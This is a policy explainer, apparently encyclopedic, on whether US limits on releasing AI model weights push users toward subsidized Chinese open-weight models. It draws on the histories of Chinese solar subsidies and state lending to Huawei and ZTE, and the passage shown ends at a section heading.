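# Do unilateral limits on releasing AI models cede ground to subsidized open-weight competitors?

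## What a release restriction is, and the claim that it helps rivals

A release restriction is a law, order or company decision that withholds an artificial intelligence (AI) model from people who would otherwise use it. Governments and developers adopt restrictions mainly for security. The strongest models can find exploitable flaws in software, and officials worry that models will also help untrained people build weapons. Critics argue that when a country holds back its own models, users turn to suppliers elsewhere, above all to Chinese companies that let anyone download their models and charge far less to run them. In the critics' view, the restricting country then loses ground to a rival without becoming much safer.

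### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

The models in dispute are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, computer code or instructions for other software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, describes how developers make one. They first design an architecture, the mathematical operations the program will perform and how these fit together. The program's output is close to meaningless until they train it, which involves feeding it huge quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates its output and repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. Architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so much of a model's value is in its weights, which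 take large clusters of specialized chips to produce. Anyone who has the weight file and the hardware to run it can use the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through a service run by the developer or its partners, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta's Llama models are an American example, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a recent Chinese one. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and put the weights online on July 27 (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Many writers call such models "open source," but the term is a little loose because developers often keep their training data private and some attach conditions. Moonshot's license, for example, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement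 with the company.

A company that hosts a closed model can watch for misuse, ban an account, add a safeguard or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a government directive. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the fact that publishing the weights ends all of these controls. Copies can travel to any country at once and run on machines the developer never sees, and users can strip out the safety features. Even if the developer declines to publish the next version, it cannot recall the last one.

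### Four ways of holding a model back

A weight restriction stops publication of a model's weights but may leave the hosted service open to everybody, while an access restriction limits who may use the hosted service. Recent American examples include a licensing rule, a bill, a review scheme and a company's own decision, and some do not fit neatly into either category.

The licensing rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The threshold was a training run of 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Officials would presume approval for applications to export to 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and the United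 Kingdom, and denial for all others.

The rule would have restricted transfers of unpublished weights but not their publication. Foreign customers could still have used American models through hosted services, and open-weight models would have needed no license. A Brazilian company that wanted its own copy of a closed frontier model would ordinarily have been refused, but a developer could have published the same weights worldwide without permission. Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration began rescinding it on May 13, 2025, two days before it was to take effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

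A bill from the year before, the *ENFORCE Act* (2024), would have reached further. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on May 8. It would have let the president require Americans to get a license before exporting a "covered" AI system, and before other activities that might support its development or use. The interim definition covered systems that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, such as making it much easier to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A system would have counted even if its developer supplied it with safeguards, and even if it lacked the dangerous ability but someone could foreseeably modify it to gain one.

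Anyone can modify a published model, so that wording affected open-weight models most. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a commentary from late 2024, said the bill could effectively prohibit American developers from releasing them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 3 on May 22, 2024, the last step that LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists. Any successor may also raise constitutional problems. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

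Pre-release review is milder, at least on paper. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A closing clause states that this section of the order does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance for releasing a model.

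The draft had been tougher, giving the government 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead," according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

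Observers disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that it works as a licensing system. Its evidence includes the June 12 directive against Anthropic's models and the launch two weeks later of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company first offered only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly settled the framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

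Anthropic has also restricted access to a model without being ordered to. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos, which could find hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and string several exploits together on its own. The company gave access to a small number of organizations through Project Glasswing. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* summarizes the purpose as giving chosen defenders a head start.

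All these measures are unilateral, meaning that one country or company applies them without a matching limit on its rivals. That would change if China restricted its own models, and Sharma notes reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of Chinese labs' most advanced models.

### The claim, link by link

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that whenever the United States makes its own models harder to obtain or less reliable, "users are merely redirected to other options." It expects that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will not wait for Washington to settle its access policies, or commit to a technology that officials can turn off. They will use what is available, which is increasingly Chinese. It also argues that restricting a model fails at its own purpose, because people can reach the same capability by other routes.

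This argument predates the models now in question. Just Security made it against the ENFORCE Act in 2024, warning that limits on American open models would hand much of the world market to adversaries. Trump gave a one-line version of it as his reason for calling off the May signing.

Spelled out, the claim has four links:

1. The rival's models are cheap because the state pays.
2. The rival can stay close behind the leader.
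3. Users who switch stay switched.
4. The restriction is what makes them switch.

State support means grants, tax relief, cheap credit, land, power or government purchases that a firm would not get on market terms. It can cover a firm's losses while the firm undercuts its competitors. It can also work more slowly, through learning-by-doing, the fall in unit cost that comes with cumulative production. The subsidy lets the firm produce more early on, which lowers its costs, and the firm may stay cheap after the subsidy ends. AI prices are usually compared per token, the unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, that developers use to measure and charge for use. If Chinese models were cheap for some other reason, American companies would still face a cheap competitor, but duties and other remedies for subsidies would not address the cause.

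Few users will switch to a much worse product just because it is cheaper, so the size of the capability gap matters. The usual measure is the lag between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. A second mover, meaning a firm that enters after the leader, saves money by copying or building on what the leader has shown to work. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Restriction could help the leader here, since a competitor cannot easily distill a model it cannot query.

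How long a loss lasts depends on whether customers are locked in, meaning that leaving a supplier would cost them more than staying. If a company moves to a Chinese model during an American shutdown and becomes locked in, a short interruption can have effects for years. Otherwise, it can move back when the shutdown ends, and the damage is a few weeks of lost sales.

For the claim to hold, users must switch to a rival's product because the restricted one is unavailable or because they no longer trust it to stay available. Customers who leave over price, or who want a model on their own machines for privacy, don't count, because they would have left anyway and lifting the restriction would not bring them back. Rising Chinese market share alone is not enough to tell the two groups apart.

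### What a country could lose

"Ceding ground" can mean losing at least three different things. The most obvious is users and revenue. The second is other countries' dependence on a supplier, which gives the supplier's government leverage. The third is the technical lead, meaning the gap between one country's best models and another's, regardless of who uses them.

These do not always happen together. If a bank downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, an American company may lose a contract while the Chinese developer earns nothing. A government can also adopt a model without depending on it. Sharma calls a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper." A developer can still use a withheld model in-house, so a country can lose customers and keep its lead for a while. Over a longer period, one loss may lead to another, because revenue from today's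 users helps pay for training the next model.

Much of the dispute over the ENFORCE Act was between people worried about losing different things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) defended controls as a way to keep a technological edge and stop adversaries from exploiting American inventions. Just Security criticized the bill out of concern over whose models the rest of the world would build on. Both sides invoked the race with China, and their arguments could both have been right.

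### The case for restricting anyway

Supporters of restriction can accept that some users will leave and still argue that the time gained is worth the loss. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in the Diffusion Rule that staged release would let people understand the risks of each generation of models, and develop safeguards, before the most advanced weights spread around the world. The argument relies on the fact that publication is permanent, so a government that has delayed release too long can still allow it, after losing some business, but cannot undo a release it allowed too early.

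McCaul compared the potential of AI to the Manhattan Project in remarks to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chaired. He urged his colleagues to keep sensitive technology from a Chinese Communist Party intent on strengthening its surveillance state and armed forces. Officials tried to limit the burden of the restrictions. The Diffusion Rule also tightened controls on the advanced chips that developers need for training, but the only models it covered were the most advanced closed ones, and it restricted their weights without restricting hosted access. The bureau expected trade in models and chips to continue largely unhindered.

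How much a restriction improves safety depends on the model's marginal risk, meaning the harm its release would make possible beyond what people could already cause with other models and tools. If a Chinese model is already free to download, withholding an equally capable American one prevents little harm. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, applied this test to open weights in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently.

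### Why solar panels and telecom equipment come up

People who expect China to win ground in AI usually have two earlier industries in mind, solar power and telecommunications equipment. Government-backed Chinese manufacturers drove down solar prices and came to make most of the world's panels, while many American and European producers closed. This history underlies the belief that a state can buy its firms a lasting cost advantage. The telecommunications example is about lock-in. Chinese state lenders financed foreign customers of Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, and those customers then found the equipment hard to remove. Sharma reports that when seven US senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese AI models, they cited the multibillion-dollar program that pays to remove Huawei equipment from American networks.

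Western governments withholding their own firms' products was not the main reason either industry changed hands, so the two cases bear on price and lock-in but provide little evidence on whether a restriction drives customers away. The telecom comparison is also weak in one respect, as Sharma concedes, because replacing a base station takes a crew and new equipment, while a customer can copy a weight file and keep it forever. Any lasting hold over that customer would have to come from the chips, the cloud services, the engineers trained on one family of models, or the next release.

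## How subsidies made Chinese solar panels cheap

In 2005, manufacturers based in Japan, Germany, the United States and other rich countries supplied about 80% of the world's solar panels. By 2023, Chinese producers accounted for more than 90% of shipments, according to the OECD. Panel prices fell by about 90% over much the same period. How far this history supports the claim about AI depends partly on how much of the change the subsidies caused.

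### Cities competing for factories

City governments provided most of the early support for solar firms. Chinese cities control land, run state-owned companies, and can offer tax breaks and cheap loans. Their officials have a personal reason to use these powers, because promotion depends partly on local economic growth. From 2007 on, cities competed to attract solar firms and to build up the ones they already had. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) gives Suntech in Wuxi and LDK Solar in Xinyu as examples of firms that worked closely with their cities. Hefei offered to cover 12% of the cost of a new production line. Guilin paid 10,000 yuan to firms whose research centers earned provincial certification.

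It is unclear how far Beijing directed state support for solar. Nahm (2023), of Johns Hopkins University, argues that the central government reacted to lower levels of government more than it guided them. It first intervened in the solar industry in 2009, and since then it has mostly dealt with problems created by badly aligned local incentives. In a review of the economic research, *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector*, Gerarden, Reguant and Xu (2025) find that provinces and cities issued most of the relevant documents, but they see this as consistent with a system in which the center encourages local experiments.

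At first the new factories sold mainly abroad, because few people in China were installing panels. Annual output grew 76% a year between 2004 and 2013. Panels are cheap to ship, so a factory with low costs could compete almost anywhere. China also subsidized wind turbines, but they are large and expensive to move, and European makers still supply most of their home market.

Many foreign solar manufacturers closed, shrank or sold themselves to competitors. The OECD acknowledges that some of this would happen in any healthy industry, because higher-cost producers normally leave when a cheaper one arrives. But it is concerned that subsidies can also drive out efficient firms and discourage new ones from entering.

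### The learning curve

In a solar factory, learning-by-doing means wasting less material, running the machines faster and making fewer faulty panels. The usual model is a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is the starting cost multiplied by (1 − *r*) to the power *n*.

Suppose the fall is 20% per doubling and that prices follow costs. The table shows what happens to a panel that starts at $100.

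| Doublings | Cumulative production (start = 1) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 |
| 1 | 2 | $80 |
| 2 | 4 | $64 |
| 3 | 8 | $51 |
| 4 | 16 | $41 |
| 5 | 32 | $33 |
| 6 | 64 | $26 |

After six doublings of cumulative production, the price is about 26% of its starting level. Starting from one unit, the first doubling takes one more unit and the sixth takes 32, so a young industry can go through several doublings in a few years. A subsidy for early output helps firms reach lower prices sooner.

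This advantage does not necessarily stay with the firm that earned it. Engineers change jobs and competitors copy each other's methods. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that a solar firm's output rose when it patented more, and also when other firms in the same province did. A subsidy to one company may therefore lower costs across the surrounding industry without giving that company much of a lead.

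Actual solar prices fell more steeply than in the example. The average module price fell 91% between 2004 and 2019, while the world's installed solar capacity grew 173-fold, or about 7.4 doublings. That is a drop of roughly 28% per doubling. At 20% per doubling, the 2019 price would have been about 19% of its 2004 level instead of 9%.

Such a calculation cannot separate learning from other changes at the time. Manufacturers may have accepted lower profits, and falling prices themselves lead people to install more panels. The curve also began outside China. Module prices fell from around $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to roughly $5 by the mid-2000s, while most production was in Japan, Europe and the United States. Chinese firms took over the technology after others had paid for much of the learning.

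### How much the subsidies caused

The effect of solar subsidies is hard to measure because cities did not hand them out at random. A city with promising solar firms might have been more likely to subsidize them, and those firms might have grown anyway. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and read every solar policy they found. They identified 78 subsidy policies, which 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted by 2020. Of these policies, 61 subsidized installation, 27 production and 12 innovation, with some covering more than one.

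They then used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. For each group of cities that introduced a subsidy in the same year, they built a comparison group from cities that never did, weighting those cities so that their combined trend before the subsidy matched that of the subsidized cities. The estimated effect is how much more the subsidized cities changed afterward than the comparison group did. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is right only if they would have kept moving in parallel without the subsidy. If officials introduced subsidies because they saw good prospects that did not yet show up in the data, the method would overstate the subsidy's effect.

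Patenting by solar firms rose by about 64% in the subsidized cities, from about 13 to 21.5 patents a year in an average city. Revenue, production capacity, exports and the number of firms rose too. The effects grew over time and were still there 13 years later. The patenting result was similar when the researchers weighted patents by how often later patents around the world cited them, a useful check because Chinese patents are fairly easy to obtain and a rise in filings alone could mean little.

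The effect on patenting depended heavily on the type of subsidy. By the paper's rough conversion of its estimates into percentages, production subsidies raised patenting by about 140%, and production and innovation subsidies together raised it by about 190%. The estimated effect of demand subsidies, which pay people to install panels, was about 27% and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Paying for installation does not necessarily help a city's own factories, because buyers can order panels from elsewhere. The study cannot directly separate the effects of innovation and production subsidies, because no city offered innovation subsidies alone.

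Production subsidies increased patenting even in cities that paid nothing for research. To test whether learning-by-doing was the reason, the researchers trained a program to identify patents for improvements in the manufacturing process, and found that those patents also increased.

In the version of their paper that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues presented in July 2026, solar firms in cities next to a subsidized one also patented more and earned more revenue. This suggests that subsidized cities did not just take business from their neighbors, which could have erased the gains at the national level.

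The researchers estimated the national effect by modeling the Chinese solar industry with and without the local subsidies. In the model, the subsidies accounted for 45% of the growth in innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and about half of the fall in price between 2006 and 2020. They brought China about $1.65 in benefits for every dollar spent, not counting climate benefits. Spending more of the same budget on innovation would have brought more benefit.

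In the model, prices fall by about 25% without subsidies and about 50% with them, so subsidies account for about half of the modeled fall. Real module prices fell by much more than 50%, and it is less certain how much of that fall the subsidies explain. The researchers also had to infer the size of the subsidies, because policy documents do not record it consistently. They estimated that production subsidies covered about 16% of production costs in the cities that offered them.

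The OECD's measure looks smaller because it averages over large firms worldwide, including those that received little. Solar was the most heavily subsidized of the 15 industries in its database between 2005 and 2024, with subsidies of about 3.2% of revenue, compared with 0.9% across all 15. Neither figure is nearly large enough to cut the price by 90% directly. Subsidies would have had to work mostly by helping firms expand, learn and survive periods of low prices.

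### What explains the rest

By this estimate, more than half of the industry's growth would have happened without the local subsidies. In a plain-language summary from March 2026, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues attribute that growth to rising energy demand in China and abroad. Governments created some of that demand. China's national Golden Sun program, which began in 2009, paid up to half the cost of grid-connected solar plants, and national feed-in tariffs followed. A feed-in tariff guarantees the owner of a solar installation a fixed price for each unit of electricity, usually well above the market rate. Since the study measured city policies, a good deal of the growth it attributes to demand still depended on state support.

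Much of the early demand came from Germany, the world's largest solar market in the early 2010s. German and Spanish feed-in tariffs for solar power reached 40 to 60 US cents per kilowatt-hour, far more than other generators received. Most panels installed in Germany came from abroad, so Germany, like a Chinese city that subsidized installation, paid for demand that factories elsewhere could meet.

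An earlier study by Gerarden, described in the review by Gerarden and colleagues, estimated how much this mattered by simulating the solar market from 2010 to 2015 with and without government payments to buyers. Without the payments, total solar installations worldwide would have grown linearly instead of exponentially, largely because manufacturers would have had less reason to improve their panels. The German tariffs alone prompted improvements that increased installation around the world, and 88% of that increase was outside Germany.

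Imported equipment probably helped too. Early Chinese manufacturers bought much of their machinery from German, Swiss and American suppliers, sometimes as complete production lines, so they could start with methods that others had developed. The size of this effect is uncertain, and the model does not separate it from other sources of growth. Evidence of the same process is firmer in wind power, where the review cites research showing that Chinese firms entering in the late 2000s benefited from foreign firms' manufacturing experience.

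The subsidies mattered alongside German money and foreign machinery. Production subsidies let Chinese firms expand just as foreign buyers were ready to pay for more panels. Without that demand, the same subsidies would presumably have led to smaller factories and slower learning. A government trying to repeat the strategy in another industry could not count on foreign demand.

### Tariffs from 2012 on

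By the time the United States and the European Union responded, Chinese firms had overtaken their competitors in market share. In 2012 the United States imposed duties on Chinese solar cells, the components that turn light into electricity, to offset subsidies and dumping (sales at unfairly low prices). The anti-dumping rates were about 18% to 32% for large manufacturers that cooperated with the investigation and about 250% for the rest. The duties did not cover panels that Chinese companies assembled from cells made elsewhere, so in 2014 the government extended them to all panels assembled in China and to panels with Taiwanese cells.

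Chinese companies then built factories in Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, which became the main sources of American solar imports. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed a 30% tariff on cells and panels from nearly all major exporters, set to fall by five percentage points a year. It also placed a tariff of up to 25% on a wide range of Chinese goods, including solar products. The Biden administration raised that tariff to 50% for solar products in 2024.

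The EU's duties ranged from about 27% to 65%, but under an agreement from December 2013, manufacturers could avoid them by selling above a minimum price and within a quota. Imports from China fell, although the decline had begun before the duties, when European governments cut their support for solar power. In 2018, after SolarWorld, the last major EU manufacturer, became insolvent, the European Commission removed the duties and the minimum price. The European market and imports from China then grew again.

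The American tariffs hurt Chinese manufacturers, according to research that Gerarden and colleagues discuss. Chinese firms paid more to produce elsewhere and lost some American sales, mainly to American companies. But Americans also installed fewer panels, and a study of home solar systems from 2012 to 2018 found that prices rose by more than the tariff. The cost to consumers far outweighed the benefit to domestic manufacturers. Panel assembly in the United States increased after 2018, but much of the investment was foreign and the factories still relied on imported cells.

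Stronger measures eventually did more to keep Chinese panels out of the American market. *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes their near-exclusion mainly to rulings against Chinese-affiliated factories in Southeast Asia and to a law that lets customs officers detain goods suspected of involving Uyghur forced labor.

Even a complete ban would protect American companies only in the American market. It would not help them sell in Pakistan, which cheap imported modules made one of the largest solar markets in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026).

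### Too many factories

Competition between cities also hurts China. Each city wants its own factory and has little reason to consider whether the world needs another. Chinese firms kept adding capacity beyond current and projected demand, especially between 2019 and 2024, and prices collapsed from 2023. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot 2026* (2026), from the solar research program of the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that module prices have fallen by more than 60% since 2023.

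The OECD concludes that the decline in panel prices reflects subsidized overcapacity as well as innovation and scale. By 2024 average prices were too low for several Chinese companies to break even. The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion that year, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*. Companies cut jobs. Tax concessions and cheap borrowing declined, but government grants stayed high.

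The losses have continued. Six leading companies lost a combined 25 billion yuan, or about $3.7 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). Wei's *Main Solar Supply Chain Loses Over 30 Billion Yuan* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, covers 22 listed companies, 19 of which lost money. Longi, one of the largest, had posted 12 quarterly losses in a row, and its debts had risen from 57% of its assets to 67%. New installations in China were 54% lower than in the same months of 2025. However, most of the big manufacturers lost less in the third quarter than in the second.

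The government is now trying to shrink the industry. *Six Solar Giants Lose 25 Billion Yuan* (Lu, 2026) reports that manufacturers expect new energy standards, which take effect in January 2027, to force out older factories. If that works, panels may become somewhat more expensive. Low prices that depend on losses last only as long as lenders, shareholders or local governments cover those losses, but low costs that come from experience can outlast the subsidies. Both losses and experience keep Chinese panels cheap, and it is difficult to tell from a panel's price how much each contributes.

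Foreign buyers would have difficulty replacing Chinese suppliers if prices rose. *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (pv magazine Australia, 2026) reports that China has about 85% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity and 95% of capacity for wafers, the thin slices of silicon used to make cells. It also cites an IEA estimate that factories elsewhere could in theory have met most of the demand for finished panels outside China in 2024, but they would still need parts from earlier in the supply chain. This dependence is weaker than dependence on imported oil, because installed panels keep working when trade stops.

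The technical lead also moved to China, though later than sales did. Before 2005 China held none of the world records for solar cell efficiency, and it now sets almost half of them. Innovation elsewhere suffered. ITIF (2020), a Washington technology policy think tank, found that patenting and research spending relative to sales dropped sharply as China's industry surged and manufacturers elsewhere closed. In preliminary work, *The Power of Industrial Policy*, Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz (2025) also find that firms more exposed to Chinese competition patented less. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues leave open whether the subsidies helped or harmed solar industries in other countries overall.

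### No one withheld the panels

No Western government kept its manufacturers from selling solar panels. Germany paid people to buy panels regardless of where they were made, and the United States and the EU taxed imports. American and European companies lost most of the market even though they could sell to nearly any customer in the world.

The solar industry is good evidence that subsidies can help build a cost advantage, at least when foreign demand is strong and manufacturers still have much to learn. It doesn't directly show what happens when a government stops its own firms from selling.

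## How credit and replacement costs kept customers with Huawei

A phone company has less freedom to change suppliers than a power company that buys Chinese solar panels, because each new part of its network has to work with the equipment it already owns. Huawei began in Shenzhen as a small seller of phone switches and is now the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, such as the base stations and routers that carry calls and data. ZTE, a smaller Chinese state-owned company, competes with it around the world. Loans from Chinese state banks helped both firms win customers, and the cost of replacing equipment kept many of them from leaving.

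### Lending to the customer

A national phone network can cost more than a billion dollars, which operators in poorer countries often cannot raise. A supplier that offers a loan with its bid may beat one that has better equipment but offers no loan.

A state bank can provide the loan in two ways, according to E-International Relations' *China's Telecommunications Boom in Africa*. With buyer's credit, the bank lends to the foreign customer, which buys the exporter's equipment and repays the bank. With seller's credit, the bank lends to the exporter, which lets the customer pay over many years and uses those payments to repay the bank.

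The policy dates to 1996, when Zhu Rongji, who then ran China's economic policy, heard that Huawei was short of money to expand abroad. He told the heads of four large banks to provide buyer's credit, according to *How China's Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation* (Atkinson, 2020), a report for the think tank ITIF, which is strongly critical of Chinese industrial policy. Two years later, China Construction Bank provided 3.9 billion yuan of buyer's credit for Huawei, 45% of the bank's total that year.

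The sums then grew. By 2011 China Development Bank, which lends in support of government policy, had lent Huawei's customers $10 billion since 2004, according to a Huawei executive. In 2009 it made $30 billion available for Huawei's customers and $15 billion for ZTE's. *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise* (Yap 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, found that in Huawei's first decade abroad, state banks lent to its customers in developing countries at about 3%, roughly half of China's benchmark rate. Atkinson cites packages with up to 30 years to repay, and some that lent 130% of the price of the equipment so that the customer could also pay for installation and training.

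Western suppliers also lent to customers, but at their own risk. Lucent, the American company that led the industry in the late 1990s, committed $5.7 billion of credit to customers in 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. Its Canadian rival Nortel lent $150 million to NETtel, a small phone company that soon went bankrupt. The highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. When a Huawei customer defaults on buyer's credit from a state bank, the bank bears most of the loss.

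A loan can also determine who gets the contract. In 2009 Huawei proposed a surveillance system for Islamabad, but Pakistan had no money for it and its rules required competitive bids. The Export-Import Bank of China offered $124.7 million over 20 years and waived most of the 3% interest, on condition that Pakistan choose Huawei. Pakistan went ahead without asking for other bids, according to court filings that Yap reviewed.

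### What the $75 billion consists of

Yap's investigation produced the best-known estimate of Chinese support for Huawei, up to $75 billion. It adds together several different kinds of help.

| Kind of support | Estimated amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, credit lines and other state lending | about $46 billion | since 1998 |
| Tax relief | up to $25 billion | 2008–2018 |
| Discounts on land | about $2 billion | 2014–2018 |
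| Grants | $1.6 billion | 2008–2018 |

The grant figure is the most reliable because it comes from Huawei's annual reports. Over five years, the grants were 17 times the similar subsidies that Finland's Nokia reported, while Sweden's Ericsson reported none. The land figure is based on comparing what Huawei paid for plots in Dongguan, in auctions that mostly drew no competing bidders, with average prices for similar land there. Tax relief resembles a grant because the company keeps the money, but other technology firms in China could claim much of it too.

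Most of the $46 billion total is credit, and a credit line is worth much less than a grant of the same size. The total matches the sum of two other figures in the investigation, more than $30 billion in credit lines for Huawei's customers and about $16 billion in loans and other financing for Huawei or its customers. A credit line is the most that customers may borrow, and Huawei said they had seldom used more than 10% of the $30 billion line. Atkinson cites a newspaper report of a $100 billion line, of which customers had also used less than 10%.

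Borrowers also have to repay the loans, so their gain is the difference between the interest they pay and what another lender would have charged. Suppose an operator borrows $100 for ten years at 3% when the market rate is 6%, and repays the whole sum at the end. Discounted at 6%, its payments are worth about $78 today, so the cheap loan is equivalent to a gift of about $22. On those terms, $10 billion of lending would be equivalent to a gift of about $2.2 billion, and the full $46 billion to about $10 billion if borrowers had used all of it.

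That calculation leaves out customers who could not have borrowed at 6%, or at all. For them, the loan may have determined whether they built a network. Even an unused credit line can help win a contract. Fred Hochberg, a former head of the US Export-Import Bank, compared Huawei to a house buyer with a large line of credit, who is a stronger bidder than one without. Other governments also support their exporters. Sweden, for example, had provided about $10 billion in credit assistance to its technology and telecom companies as of 2018.

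Huawei said the investigation was based on "false information and poor reasoning" and threatened to sue, according to SiliconANGLE. A company vice-president acknowledged that Huawei received some policy support but said foreign technology firms in China could get the same kind, and denied "any additional or special treatment," the South China Morning Post reported. Huawei also pointed to its own research spending of more than $73 billion over ten years, according to Huawei Central's *Huawei shuts down report of receiving $75 billion support from Chinese state*.

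Huawei is right that its grants were small for a company of its size and that the credit line overstates what customers borrowed. It also said that lenders met only 10% of its financing needs, mostly at commercial rates and from banks outside China. But that figure covers only Huawei's own borrowing. When a state bank lends directly to a phone company in Africa, the phone company owes the debt and Huawei gets the sale. The Pakistani loan, which required that Huawei get the work, is also hard to reconcile with the denial of special treatment.

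### A reserved market at home

The $75 billion doesn't include the value of selling in China with limited foreign competition, which Atkinson considers the biggest subsidy. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2002 that without such protection "Huawei would no longer exist."

In 1982 China imported all its telecom equipment. Foreign companies that wanted to keep selling there had to build factories in China with local partners, and by 2000 these joint ventures supplied 60% of the market and Chinese firms the other 40%. Engineers who had trained in the joint ventures took what they knew to other Chinese companies. The government also paid for China's first home-grown digital phone switch, in 1991, and the team that developed it advised Huawei and ZTE. Huawei was thus a second mover that got a good deal of help from the companies it later overtook.

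The state-owned phone companies then gave most of their business to Chinese suppliers. When China Mobile, the largest of them, ordered about 232,000 5G base stations, Huawei got 57%, ZTE 29% and Ericsson 11.5%. In 2020 China had about half of the world's 5G base stations, so even a small part of that market was worth having. Large, predictable orders let Huawei spread its research costs over more sales and kept money coming in when operators elsewhere cut back.

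### Ethiopia and its sole supplier

Ethiopia shows how a loan can tie a customer to a supplier. In 2006 its state phone monopoly, later renamed Ethio Telecom, agreed to buy all its equipment from ZTE for three years. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, reports in *Government of Ethiopia secures 4.75-year maturity extension* that the agreement was worth $1.9 billion, and that ZTE lent Ethiopia $1.53 billion of that with backing from China Development Bank. The World Bank found no evidence of a competitive tender, or of a commercial reason to give one supplier such a large contract. Some of the phone company's executives had objected.

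Ethiopia had almost 17 years to repay ZTE, at one percentage point above LIBOR, then the standard benchmark for lending between banks. ZTE reportedly paid 1.5 points above LIBOR on its own ten-year loan from the state bank, so it lent at a lower rate and for longer than it borrowed. But its equipment was expensive. The head of ZTE's Ethiopian business argued that the high prices were fair because the company would wait 13 years for its money, according to The Wall Street Journal's *ZTE at Risk of Losing Ethiopia Telecom Contract* (2014).

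Ethiopia's mobile network grew from fewer than 1.2 million subscribers in September 2007 to about 17.5 million in 2012. But customers complained about call quality, the internet stayed slow, and officials still thought ZTE's prices were too high.

In 2013, Ethiopia split a $1.6 billion contract for the next expansion equally between ZTE and Huawei. Each company lent Ethiopia $800 million for 13 years at an initial rate of about 2%, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $800 million export seller's credit to ZTE*. AidData estimates that 37% of the ZTE loan's value was effectively a gift, a larger share than in the example above.

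ZTE and Ethio Telecom soon fell out. An Ethiopian minister said ZTE refused to replace the old network in the capital, Addis Ababa, unless it got another $150 million. Ethiopia went to Ericsson and Nokia, but people familiar with the talks doubted that either could provide enough financing. The minister said Nokia did not reply. Ericsson offered to take over four of ZTE's six regions for $550 million, with a ten-year loan at 7.5%. At that rate, Ethiopia would have paid about $30 million more interest in the first year than on a Chinese loan of the same size. Ethiopia negotiated the rate down somewhat, but it stayed above ZTE's.

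When Ericsson was about to sign, ZTE returned and agreed to replace the old network at no extra charge. ZTE kept the remaining two regions and signed a new $300 million credit agreement in December 2014, according to AidData. Ethiopia had regained some bargaining power, but only by accepting a more expensive loan. Huawei did its half of the work without any known dispute.

*Chinese Telecommunications Companies in Ethiopia* (2020), a case study of one of these suppliers, finds that the company reorganized and changed how it did business as the government made Chinese firms compete. In 2021 Ethiopia went further and licensed a second phone company, led by Kenya's Safaricom, for $850 million, according to IFC (2022), the World Bank's private investment arm. The debt from 2006 has outlasted the monopoly, and after a rescheduling, the last payment to ZTE is due in June 2028.

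### The cost of taking equipment out

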